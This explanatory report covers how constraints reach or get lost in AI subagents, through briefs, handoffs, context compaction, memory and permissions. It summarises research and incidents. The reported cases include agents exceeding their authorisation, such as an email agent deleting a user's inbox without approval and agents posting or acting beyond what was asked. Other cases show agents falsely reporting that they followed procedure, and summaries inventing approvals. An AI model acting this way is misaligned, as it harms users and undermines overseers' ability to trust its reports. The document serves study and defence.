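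Other agents checked a rule and misread the result, or skipped the check. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly flagged a $7,500 item that a junior analyst had approved for himself, then wrongly concluded that the analyst was the company's financial controller. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a laboratory result that had expired the day before. It never opened the result, but reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Agents gave a similar assurance at the end of nearly every failed trial, so a company can't use an agent's report as evidence that the agent followed the policy.

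A separate check before each action can help. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) added a second agent that reads the conversation and the policy, and tells the first agent how to correct a proposed action. In tests on a simulated airline's customer service, the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose by 12 percentage points with GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For rules that a program can test, *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites ContextCov, which turns written instructions into executable checks and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

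## What a subagent inherits from the agent that starts it

When the orchestrator delegates the vendor email, the harness builds a new input for the subagent that will send it. Apart from its trained behaviour, the subagent can follow only the rules in this input and any it finds while working. The product and its settings determine whether the input includes the company's managed file, the repository's instruction file and the engineer's own words.

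### From the decision to delegate to the first action

A subagent typically starts like this:

1. The orchestrator decides to delegate and picks a kind of subagent, often from a short description of each kind.
2. It writes a brief, the text that tells the subagent what to do.
3. The harness supplies a system prompt.
4. The harness adds none, some or all of the orchestrator's conversation.
5. It may load instruction files.
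6. It gives the subagent tools and sets its permissions.

The orchestrator, a language model, does the first two steps. Ordinary code does the rest, although in some products the orchestrator chooses how much of the conversation to copy. If code loads the review rule, the subagent receives it every time the settings are the same, but if the rule can arrive only through the brief, the subagent receives it only when the orchestrator mentions it.

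The difference grows when subagents start their own subagents. Suppose each agent that receives the review rule includes it in the next brief 95% of the time, another invented figure. After three levels of delegation, the subagent receives the rule about 86% of the time. A rule in an instruction file isn't lost this way, because the harness loads the file afresh for each subagent.

Users can choose a subagent without having full control over its brief. In Claude Code, an engineer can choose a subagent by typing its name after an @ sign. According to Anthropic's documentation, the engineer's message still goes to the main agent, which writes the brief. If an engineer types "@mailer send this once security has reviewed it", the brief that the mailer subagent receives may omit the condition about security review.

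A subagent in Claude Code treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction for its task. But when the subagent reports back, the harness adds a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval in the report do not carry the user's authority.

### Three ways to fill the new input

Many products start a subagent with a fresh input and a written brief. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes separate contexts as the usual arrangement in mainstream harnesses. Separate contexts keep the long text from exploratory work from crowding the main agent's input, and subagents can work in parallel.

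A subagent that starts with a fresh input depends heavily on its brief. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, a manual page for the Hermes agent, gives "Fix the error" as an example of a bad brief, because nothing in the subagent's input identifies the error. The better version gives the file, the line, the cause and the Python version.

When a brief leaves out a fact, the omission tends to be noticed because the subagent can't find the file or fix the error. A missing constraint is harder to notice because it usually makes the task easier. If the brief omits the review rule, for example, the mail subagent still has the address and the attachment, so it can send the email without waiting for review.

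In a curated handoff, a person, a program or the orchestrator selects parts of the existing context to pass on. Hermes does this with a fixed rule when a user types /review to have a second agent check the work. The reviewer receives the last ten messages between the user and the main agent, without tool output or system messages, plus the names of any skills the main agent had loaded. Ten messages are often enough to show what the work is, but if the user wrote "don't send anything until I've seen the final version" fifteen messages ago, the reviewer won't see it.

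The third design copies the orchestrator's whole context. Claude Code calls such a subagent a fork. It starts with the same system prompt, tools, model and message history as its parent, and only its final result returns to the parent's conversation. The fork receives the engineer's condition in its original wording, as long as the parent's context still contains it.

### What four products pass on

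The table shows what each product's documentation described on the date in its column heading, except for two older Cursor entries, which carry their own date. Cursor's *Subagents* covers a coding tool that was renamed Grok Build on November 30, 2026, but kept its harness, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

| | Claude Code (Nov 25, 2026) | OpenAI Multi-agent (Nov 22, 2026) | Cursor (Nov 30, 2026) | Hermes (Oct 23, 2026) |
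|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The subagent's own; a fork gets the parent's | A fixed developer message from OpenAI; unclear whether the application's own message always arrives | The subagent's own | Built from the brief, plus project files |
| Conversation | None; a fork gets all of it | As much as the delegating agent chooses | None | None; /review passes ten messages |
| Instruction files | All levels of CLAUDE.md, with exceptions | The service doesn't load any | AGENTS.md (Feb 2026) | Project files such as AGENTS.md |
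| User rules | The user's CLAUDE.md, with exceptions | No separate layer | Not inherited (Feb 2026) | SOUL.md, the personality file, left out |
| Tools | The parent's, minus some; a fork gets all | The same for every agent | The parent's, except in the cloud | The parent's, minus five |
| Permissions | The parent's mode by default | The application's own checks on the tools it runs | Optional read-only setting | No tools that the parent lacks, by default |

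If the company puts the review rule in Claude Code's main system prompt, an ordinary subagent won't receive it, because each kind of subagent has its own system prompt. For unattended runs, an administrator can add the rule to every subagent's system prompt with a command-line option. The managed CLAUDE.md is a better place, since the harness loads it automatically for most subagents.

Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan subagents, however, start without any CLAUDE.md files, to save time and money. Other subagents have an optional setting that skips the user's and project's files but keeps the managed ones. If an administrator deploys a subagent centrally with that setting, it skips the managed files too, so the security office could switch off its own rule in a subagent it wrote.

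Anthropic argues that most rules don't need to reach Explore, Plan or subagents with this setting, because the main agent still has the full CLAUDE.md when it reads their results. This is reasonable for a subagent that only searches. If the subagent finds incident reports containing customers' names, the main agent can still apply the review rule before anything leaves the company. The argument is much weaker for a subagent that sends email, because it has already sent the file by the time the main agent reads the result. Anthropic advises users to have a rule restated in the brief if the subagent needs it.

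In OpenAI's service, the delegating agent uses the fork_turns parameter to set how much context it passes on. OpenAI also gives every agent a developer message that explains how to delegate and exchange messages, and developers can't edit or remove it. The guide doesn't specify whether the application's own developer message reaches a subagent that starts without copied turns. A company that relies on that message for its review rule should test whether it does.

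Checking the brief is also hard. The service encrypts messages between agents, including the brief in its example of a new subagent. The application can detect that one agent started another, but its log won't show whether the brief mentioned the review. The company would have to infer this from what the subagent did, or ask the subagent.

### npm, pnpm and a missing rule

Cursor lets a person write standing instructions for the agent in a layer called User Rules. In *Sub-agents do not follow rules*, a February 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, a user described strict rules to use pnpm and never npm, two programs that install JavaScript packages. The main agent started subagents to run some tests, and the subagents kept trying to run npm commands.

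Cursor replied that this was a known issue and confirmed that subagents did not inherit User Rules from the parent. It suggested writing the rule into a custom subagent's prompt or moving it to AGENTS.md, which subagents did receive. A second user worked around the issue by repeating the rule in any chat message likely to start subagents.

An earlier thread, *Subagents do not receive User Rules*, reported the same gap in a test version from January 2026. The poster asked a subagent to list the rules in its system prompt without opening any files, then compared the answer with the main agent's. This test, like the one Sarajčić recommends, relies on the model to report its own prompt accurately, so Cursor's confirmation makes the finding much more reliable.

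Cursor's November guide describes subagents as starting with a clean context and a prompt from the parent agent. It doesn't mention User Rules, so the February reply is still the clearest account of them, though Cursor may have changed the behaviour since.

As at Optimum Codegen, the rule had never reached the agents, so stronger wording would not have helped. Moving the rule unchanged to AGENTS.md could fix the problem, but that file belongs to the project, so one person's preference would then apply to everyone who works on the project.

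Defaults also change quickly. In a guide published in early 2026, Anthropic told developers that subagents could not start their own subagents. By November, Claude Code allowed three layers of subagents. It also let the main agent start forks without being asked, first in interactive terminal sessions and then more widely. A company that checked in March which rules reached its subagents would have had to check again, even if nobody had edited a rule.

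### Permissions take a different route

The user in the npm case had already allowed pnpm commands to run without approval, but the subagent did not have the instruction to use pnpm. The user had to open the subagent and change npm to pnpm by hand.

This mismatch is more dangerous when a subagent has its parent's power to act but not the rule that limits it. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether subagents inherit permissions in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They ran each program in a fresh, isolated container with no route to the internet and connected all three to the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. A subagent then tried to write a file outside the workspace, the folder where the agent was supposed to work, under three permission modes: the default, one that accepts file edits, and one that bypasses approval.

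In all 45 runs, five for each of nine combinations of program and mode, the subagent could write there exactly when its parent could. The researchers report only that they saw no exception, and five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The test also covered only one kind of action. Still, the pattern was the same in three programs from three companies. The subagents' permissions never exceeded their parents', as attenuation requires, but they weren't narrowed to fit the task either.

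Claude Code's documentation describes a similar rule. A subagent's definition can set a permission mode, but the subagent runs in the main conversation's mode instead if that mode accepts edits, bypasses approval or leaves approval to an automatic classifier. A company that wants its mail subagent to have less freedom than the orchestrator should therefore remove tools from the subagent or block particular commands for the whole session. Those limits and the company's hooks still apply when the subagent inherits the main conversation's mode.

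Permissions can also spread from a subagent to the main agent. When a background subagent in Claude Code needs approval, the request appears in the user's main session. If the user approves it for the rest of the session, the approval also applies to the main agent, even if the user meant to trust only that subagent with one task.

Hermes is more restrictive. The parent can't choose its subagent's tools, so it can't hand over a tool that it lacks. By default, Hermes also withholds five tools even if the parent has them, including those for sending messages, scheduling work and writing to shared memory. A subagent could draft the vendor summary, but the main agent would have to use the messaging tool, so the agent that has read the engineer's conversation would decide whether to send it. However, subagents keep their access to the command line, which might offer another way to send a file.

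An official add-on for Hermes can undo part of this protection by letting a subagent run under another of the user's profiles, with that profile's credentials and command-line rules. Nous Research warns users to list only profiles whose access they are willing to let the current profile's agent use.

OpenAI's service gives every agent the same tools. When an agent calls a tool that the company's own application runs, the application receives the call along with the agent's name. It could accept calls to the mail tool from only one agent, whatever instructions the briefs contained.

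A subagent may also be unable to ask the user about an unclear rule. Claude Code removes the tool for asking questions from every subagent except a fork, and Hermes blocks its equivalent. A mail subagent that cannot tell whether the vendor counts as "outside" the company can either return to the orchestrator with the question or guess. Claude Code passes permission requests to the engineer, but these requests cover whether an action may go ahead, not what the security office meant by a word.

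### Why copying everything is not a simple cure

If subagents lose rules because they start without the parent's context, one remedy is to give each of them a full copy of it. Claude Code calls a subagent started this way a fork. When the task needs the same background, a fork can cost less than a fresh subagent, because it begins with text that the model has already processed for the parent.

In Claude Code, a fork is the subagent design that passes on the most instructions, but it also receives exactly the tools its parent has, without the usual removals. A fork of the orchestrator would see the engineer's conversation and could do everything the orchestrator can. The company could instead define a mail subagent with only two tools, but that subagent wouldn't see the conversation.

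A full copy also contains everything the parent has since abandoned, including early drafts, wrong guesses, and figures it later corrected. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) measured how this material affects a subagent. They gave models tasks such as adding up amounts by category and choosing the right answer from a fixed set. The input always contained all the evidence needed, so a subagent could ignore any inherited notes and still succeed.

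They compared three policies:

- RESET gives the subagent only the evidence.
- SELECTIVE adds a note with the parent's current, useful conclusion.
- FULL adds the same note and between 1 and 32 copies of an earlier conclusion that the parent has replaced.

The models came from the Qwen3 family and had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows approximate accuracy, calculated from the reported scores and differences.

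| Model | RESET (%) | SELECTIVE (%) | FULL, 32 old copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53 | 82 | 53 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66 | 97 | 47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 82 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 100 | 100 |

With 32 old copies, the 1.7B model's accuracy was 0.19 below its score with no inherited notes. The smallest model scored about the same either way, because the harm from the old notes cancelled the benefit of the current one. The three larger models did better with the full copy than with a fresh start. Hu and Ramachandran use the term "danger band" for the range of ability in which inheriting everything does net harm.

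The harm came from what the old notes meant, not from their length alone. When the researchers replaced the old conclusions with neutral text of the same length, the 1.7B model did much better than with a fresh start. It also did better when they repeated the correct note.

The researchers also had a parent model write the notes itself. The parent drew a conclusion from some of the transactions, then received the rest and had to correct its conclusion. The subagent inherited the parent's text. The 1.7B model lost 0.43, partly because some parents never made the correction properly. Among parents that corrected themselves properly, the loss was 0.26, based on only 30 cases.

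Larger models depended on having the current note beside the old ones. When the input contained only the evidence and old conclusions, the 4B and 8B models followed the old conclusion at least 90% of the time, although they could have worked out the right answer. They seem to have handled the full copy by comparing the current note with the old ones rather than by discounting inherited text in general.

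A larger model was not robust on every task either. In tests on another model family, Llama 3.1 8B stayed robust when counting items, but on a harder version of the addition task its accuracy was 0.14 lower than with a fresh start.

Passing on only the current note beat the full copy on all three datasets. With 32 old copies, the average gain was 0.21 on the counting and addition tasks. It was 0.10 on MuSiQue and 0.07 on HotpotQA, two existing sets of questions that require several facts to answer. On the counting and addition tasks, nearly all of the gain came from the two smallest models, while the 4B and 8B models gained only 0.02 to 0.03.

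These figures are an upper limit on what curation can achieve, because the researchers knew which conclusion was current and supplied only that one. An orchestrator has to work out which conclusion is current. The researchers also tried sending weaker models a fresh input and stronger ones a full copy. This helped on the tasks used to set the threshold between the two groups of models, but it worsened results on MuSiQue and had no clear effect on HotpotQA.

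Hu and Ramachandran tested small models with outdated conclusions rather than rules. The subagent could check a wrong total against the evidence, but it couldn't learn from the incident reports whether the review rule was still in force. The products in the table also usually run on much larger models. The study is a reason to test full copies before relying on them, but it isn't evidence that a fork of a frontier model would break the company's rule.

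The vendor email could produce a similar situation. Suppose the engineer asks three times for the summary to go out today, then agrees to wait for the security review. A fork inherits all four messages, and the subagent has to work out that the last one replaced the others. A curated handoff could pass on only the final agreement, "send after the security review", which is shorter and clearer. But whoever writes the handoff can leave out the review, which the full copy would include.

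### Changes that come after the start

Even a complete copy is out of date as soon as somebody changes an instruction. If the engineer learns that the figures are wrong and tells the orchestrator to hold the email, the mail subagent is still working from the input it received at the start. Hu and Ramachandran cite a 2026 study by Cai and colleagues that identified the failure of corrections to reach running subagents as a hazard in several vendors' frameworks.

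All four products let the orchestrator send a subagent further messages or resume its work, so the orchestrator can pass on the correction if it identifies which subagents are affected. In Claude Code, the engineer can also open the subagent's transcript and type the correction directly, so the orchestrator doesn't reword it.

According to the Hermes documentation, a parent's new instruction to a running subagent waits in a queue until the subagent's next step and never interrupts a tool call in progress. If the subagent finishes before reading the instruction, Hermes adds a note to its result quoting the missed instruction. The parent can then send the instruction again as a follow-up, which works if a draft needs another edit. But if the subagent was already sending the email when the parent told it not to, the parent can only learn from the note that the instruction came too late.

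## How constraints weaken when they are summarised or handed on

An orchestrator can mention the review rule in its brief but describe the approval as a formality that can come later. It might write, "Security will want to approve this at some point, but the vendor needs it today."

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of weakening, and one of its examples closely resembles the vendor email. Someone asks for a redacted summary to go to a vendor before a deadline, but the policy requires a security review first. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing, but the handoff then describes the approval as "a formality" that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The receiving agent acknowledges the missing approval and asks to send the file anyway.

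### Four fields

The researchers describe a constraint that blocks an action with four fields. The table applies them to the vendor email.

| Field | What it records | In the vendor email | A weakened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Whether the action is blocked | Do not send the summary yet | "Ideally reviewed before sending" |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | The security team approves this version of the file | "Security knows about the file" |
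| Responsible authority | Who can lift the block | The security team | "Make sure you're happy with it" |
| Fallback | What the agent may do in the meantime | Request a review and tell the engineer that the email will be late | No alternative to sending |

Sun and colleagues distinguish between mentioning a constraint and preserving its force. A handoff mentions the review rule if a reader could learn from it that a review is missing, but it preserves the rule's force only if it still makes sending the file conditional on that review. The orchestrator's sentence about security mentions the prerequisite and the authority, so a search for "security" and "approve" would find both, but the sentence includes no stop status or fallback.

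A brief with all four fields can be short: "Do not send the summary until the security team has approved this version. If they have gone home, request a review and tell the engineer that the email will go tomorrow."

### Handoffs under pressure

Each trial in the experiment had three stages. A reviewer with access to the full policy identified the unmet condition. A separate model call then wrote a handoff, such as a summary, a plan or a note. Finally, an executor that couldn't see the policy read the handoff and chose from a fixed list of actions. The tasks included exporting customer data, sharing files outside a company and changing audit logs.

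The main experiment had 1,296 trials on six model configurations. The reviewer found the problem in every trial, and nobody granted approval afterwards, so any weakening of the constraint happened in the handoff. The table shows seven of the 14 conditions.

| How the handoff treated the constraint | Constraints weakened (%) | Forbidden actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0 | 0 |
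| Left the approval to the next agent (ownership deferral) | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Cited a similar case or exception | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Summarised it over several steps (multihop compression) | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Summarised it but kept the fields | 27.8 | 0 |

Ownership deferral replaces a duty assigned to a named party with a check that the next agent may or may not make. For example, "the security team must approve this" might become "whoever sends this should confirm the approvals". Each agent can then assume that another is responsible.

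Multihop compression weakened nearly every constraint but led to only about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. A vague summary may leave the executor cautious, whereas a handoff that passes on the decision may give it a reason to proceed. The comparison is rough because the two conditions came from different sets of trials. The model also wrote all the steps of the multihop compression in a single reply, so the multihop result doesn't come from a real chain of agents.

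Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of constraints but never took a forbidden action. DeepSeek's V4 Pro with reasoning weakened 64.8% and took forbidden actions in 58.3% of trials.

### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

The researchers then compared two kinds of repair on the same 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. One restored the missing fields to the text, and the other left the text unchanged but had the executor check for authorisation before acting. They ran each handoff through two executor setups, for 128 runs per repair.

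| Repair | Executor recognised the block (%) | Forbidden actions (%) | Handoffs with the constraint intact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 85.2 | 4.7 |
| All four fields restored | 99.2 | 0 | 100 |
| All restored except the stop status | 40.6 | 7.0 | 0 |
| All restored except the fallback | 91.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Light authorisation check | 77.3 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Strict authorisation check | 85.9 | 0 | 4.7 |

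For the restored handoffs, the last column follows from the scoring, because the researchers counted a handoff as intact once they had inserted all four fields. The real result is therefore the executor's behaviour. Restoring the fallback also replaced the handoff's recommended action with a safe one, and that alone might have stopped the forbidden actions. But executors took no forbidden actions even when the researchers restored everything except the fallback and left the old recommendation in place.

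A related test restored one field at a time. With none restored, executors took the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Restoring only the prerequisite lowered this to 73.4%, while restoring only the stop status lowered it to zero. If the orchestrator can add only one phrase to its brief, "do not send" will probably be more effective at preventing the action than "security has not approved this". The subagent would still need the other fields to know when it may send the file and whom to ask.

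An authorisation check stops the email from being sent, but the handoff still describes the review as a formality. Anyone who looks only at the outcome would conclude that the handoff had worked. If the orchestrator saves the handoff in the project's notes, another agent that isn't subject to a check may read it next week and send the file. Someone who audits the notes later might also conclude that the security team had never really required a review.

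A company that checks every outgoing email may decide to accept poor handoffs. It would then depend on the check running before every action the rule covers, including uploads and shared links.

### What the trials leave open

The executor's instructions account for some of the forbidden actions. The researchers told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and any caveat in it as non-blocking, so an executor that complied would usually act once the constraint had become a caveat. It also couldn't look up the policy. A real agent, such as the company's mail subagent, could do much better if it opened the policy page or received the review rule through a managed CLAUDE.md.

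The researchers also created each kind of pressure on purpose, so their results show what happens when an orchestrator defers ownership, but not how often orchestrators do so in ordinary work. The tasks were synthetic and the permissions never changed, so the trials didn't test whether an agent lifts a constraint when it should, such as after the security team approves the file.

The main measure of weakening seems sound. Five other models scored 240 of the handoffs with the condition hidden, and their majority verdict matched the original scoring in 93% of the clear cases. Agreement was only 65% on whether a handoff named the responsible authority, so findings about that field are less certain.

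### When the orchestrator adds too much

A brief can also contain instructions that nobody gave. *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a May 2026 version of the tool, describes a one-line message that a user typed to a subagent called dev-backend. The message said the work looked great and asked for pull requests (proposed code changes for other people to review). The subagent already had the team's instructions for writing them.

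Cursor's main agent turned this line into a long brief. It added descriptions of the repositories, a guess at a branch name, its own outline for the pull requests and a list of steps. The user said some of the added context was out of date and complained that it made the subagent fail or ignore its original instructions.

The brief also said that "commits and pushes are authorized" because the user had asked for pull requests. This was a fair inference, since opening a pull request normally requires both. But the user hadn't written it, and the subagent couldn't tell the user's decision from the orchestrator's inference. In the vendor example, an orchestrator could similarly infer that an engineer who wants the summary sent today has authorised sending it, and state that in the brief as fact.

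A Cursor representative replied that the main agent was following its instructions, which tell it to "provide a highly detailed task description with all necessary context". The representative also wondered whether the model was partly at fault. This is one user's complaint, but it shows a problem with asking for more detail to fix thin briefs. The orchestrator may add details that are stale or inferred.

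One remedy would be to pass on the user's exact words in a separate field from the orchestrator's additions. The subagent could then see that the user had asked for pull requests and the orchestrator had added the rest.

### The inbox incident

An agent can lose a constraint without delegating anything. After compaction, it continues from a summary much as a subagent works from a brief.

The best-known example happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. Yue had spent weeks testing OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email and calendar, on a small test inbox. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*'s *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that when Yue used the agent on her real inbox, it deleted her emails without asking for confirmation. Goldman describes the loss as her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety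 director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts it at hundreds of emails.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

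That explanation is plausible, but Yue thought it might be incomplete. Before the incident, she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one. Compaction may have removed the instruction to wait, and a leftover instruction may also have encouraged the agent to act.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an agent that ran on gpt-oss-120b and could list, read and delete emails. They gave it nearly the same instruction as Yue's and compacted the session at 100,000 tokens. They then sent a scripted message telling it to carry on, such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

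Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%), and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so a missing instruction can't explain those deletions. In one session from the main test, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam. An agent that reads such a summary has to reconcile the user's instruction to wait with a task that now includes deleting.

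### Which rules a summary drops

Wang and colleagues then tested several compaction methods with 15 constraints, which they inserted into long conversations and records of agents' work. On average, the methods kept 17% of the constraints. But in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next compaction in 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code.

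The two studies measured different situations. Wang and colleagues used constraints that had no connection with the surrounding text, and in one set they joined an average of 128 unrelated conversations to reach the required length. Many of the constraints in the coding sessions described the software the user wanted, so a summary of the work would naturally include them.

The 81% average also covers large differences between types of constraint. Summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a prohibition, but it may then do the task incorrectly.

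An agent can also recover some kinds of instructions from its files. If a summary omits the repository's indentation rule, the agent can see two-space indentation in the existing code. But it would find no sign of the security review in the incident reports or the draft.

Long tasks can involve many compactions. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, an agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth nearly two, and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt for writing the summaries contained an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

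Despite these losses, compacting early and often made no meaningful difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Agents broke the rules in some runs, but the violations began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started.

Each summary starts from the one before it, so the losses build up (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). Summaries can also add things that were never in the session. Woolford and Suzuki's *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) cites a study in which agents' summaries of their own work included permissions with no basis in the history, and false approvals led to unauthorised actions.

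### Where the rule sits and who writes the summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested company rules like the one about customer data. Seven models worked on nine tasks, each with a rule early in the session and a later request that would break it. With the rule in view, no model broke it. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of trials, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule.

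Compaction had the greatest effect on rules that a model wouldn't follow without being told. For five organisational rules, such as a spending limit, it raised violations by 50 percentage points. The increase was 62 points for a rule against emailing people outside the company, which resembles the review rule. For four rules that models' safety training already supports, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, the average increase was six points. A company that tests its agents with obviously harmful requests could therefore miss most of the violations that compaction causes.

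The placement of the rule also mattered. Chen gave three models the same organisational rules in different parts of the input.

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 |
| User's standing instruction | 50 |
| Memory entry | 45 |
| Tool output | 33 |

The system message survived because the harness did not compact it. Where the company puts its review rule can therefore determine how much authority the rule has and whether it lasts through a long session. If the rule is sent as a user message, someone needs to check whether the harness reloads it after each compaction.

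The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke organisational rules in 1 of 15 trials when it acted on its own summaries, and in 8 of 15 when a DeepSeek model wrote them. The samples are small, but the gap is large. A company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries could make its agent less safe without changing the agent's own model or instructions.

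Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, which probably made the losses worse. When he lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

### Keeping constraints out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to keep the rules word for word. Chen had the harness store each rule separately and insert it unchanged after every compaction, a method he calls constraint pinning. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the basic test. The pinned text took about 47 tokens. In a separate test with three models, the agents still completed 99% of the actions the rules allowed.

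In a similar approach, Wang and colleagues used a separate component to extract the user's constraints and add them to the end of the summary. This kept over 90% of constraints in all three of their controlled settings. Asking the ordinary summariser to look for constraints also helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% on the long chat conversations.

Pinning works only for rules the harness can identify and quote. The harness also has to detect when a rule no longer applies. If it keeps inserting "do not send until the security team has approved the file" after the team has approved it, the agent may hold the email for no reason. A record with a prerequisite field would help, because the harness could mark the condition as met.

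Agents also need to remember things other than rules, such as methods they have worked out. Woolford and Suzuki studied a coding session in which an agent had worked out how to do exactly what the user wanted. After compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that its earlier approach was impossible. They restarted the session from just before the compaction and compared three ways of shortening it, with 35 runs for each.

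The researchers designed a compaction method that keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word. It preserved the original plan about twice as often as either of the two alternatives, one of which was an ordinary summary. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. The result comes from a single session, and the researchers were testing their own method, but they also found the advantage with a second model.

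Woolford and Suzuki point out that a summary restates the agent's position in new words, which can change how settled a decision seems. If the agent has decided to wait for the security review, but the summary lists "possible security review" among the open questions, the agent may reconsider the decision even though nothing has changed.

### Preferences stored in memory

Many agents also have a memory, which stores facts and preferences from earlier sessions and adds some of them to later inputs. After Yue's inbox incident, her agent told her it had written a new rule into its memory, requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. The rule might prevent a repeat, but what an agent reads from memory can conflict with its other instructions.

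Memory can also turn a casual preference into something like an instruction. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with memories of a user's private life. One memory was that the user liked to skim novels. This shouldn't affect how thoroughly an agent checks data before merging a large product catalogue, but it could lead the agent to choose a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one.

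Depending on the model, these memories moved 38 to 83% of the important settings to a worse value, compared with 5 to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to cause as much trouble as possible, so these are worst-case figures. The effect persisted with three widely used memory systems, which often removed the personal context and stored the preference as a general directive, leaving no sign that "prefers quick checks" had been about novels. The engineer's impatience with slow restaurants might similarly reach the mail subagent as "dislikes waiting".

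A stored instruction can be relevant and still conflict with another source. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) examines conflicts between users' stored memories and skills, the reusable procedures that developers write for agents. Both appeared in the same part of the input, and nothing indicated which should take precedence. In one scenario, the user's memory forbade database migrations without approval, while the skill told the agent to migrate the database immediately if it found a mismatch.

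Pandey ran 52 scenarios on three open-weight models, for 1,383 runs in total. When the skill and the memory conflicted, neither consistently took precedence. When the memory contained a prohibition from the user and the skill contained none, gpt-oss-20b obeyed the prohibition in 72% of runs, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 3%. For conflicts over facts and procedures, moving the skill closer to the request made all three models follow the skill more often. For conflicts over reply format, the same move had no effect on gpt-oss and made the two Llama models follow the skill less often.

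In 89% of runs, the agent didn't mention the conflict in its reply. In nearly all the runs where it used a tool, it wrote no text, so a user would have seen only that the action had happened.

Pandey also added an explicit combining rule, a sentence stating that skills take absolute precedence over memory. The two larger models followed it most of the time. With the rule, gpt-oss-20b violated the user's prohibition in 90% of runs, up from 28%, and stopped to ask the user less often.

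The sentence made gpt-oss more predictable, as an explicit rule should. But a developer might add such a sentence to settle disagreements about server addresses, without considering that some users had saved prohibitions. If the company's product team did this, a skill that automatically sends outage summaries could override the engineer's saved instruction to show her the final version first.

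## Enforcing limits with permissions instead of instructions

A mail tool that refuses unreviewed attachments would stop the draft even if the orchestrator left the review rule out of its brief, because a permission doesn't depend on what the model has read or remembered. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely, while access control removes the option.

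### How often agents exceed their authority

Permissions take work to set up and sometimes block useful actions, so a company might prefer to trust agents to stay within their instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases of agents doing something their users had not authorised. Each task has a request, criteria for finishing it and a list of actions outside the request. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user hasn't authorised it to post from their account.

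The test environment left the unauthorised actions possible by design, but every task could be completed without them. Agents could also ask a simulated user questions. Four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, attempted every task in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The rate was almost the same (19.1%) in runs that completed the task, so completing it is no evidence that the agent stayed within its authority. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%).

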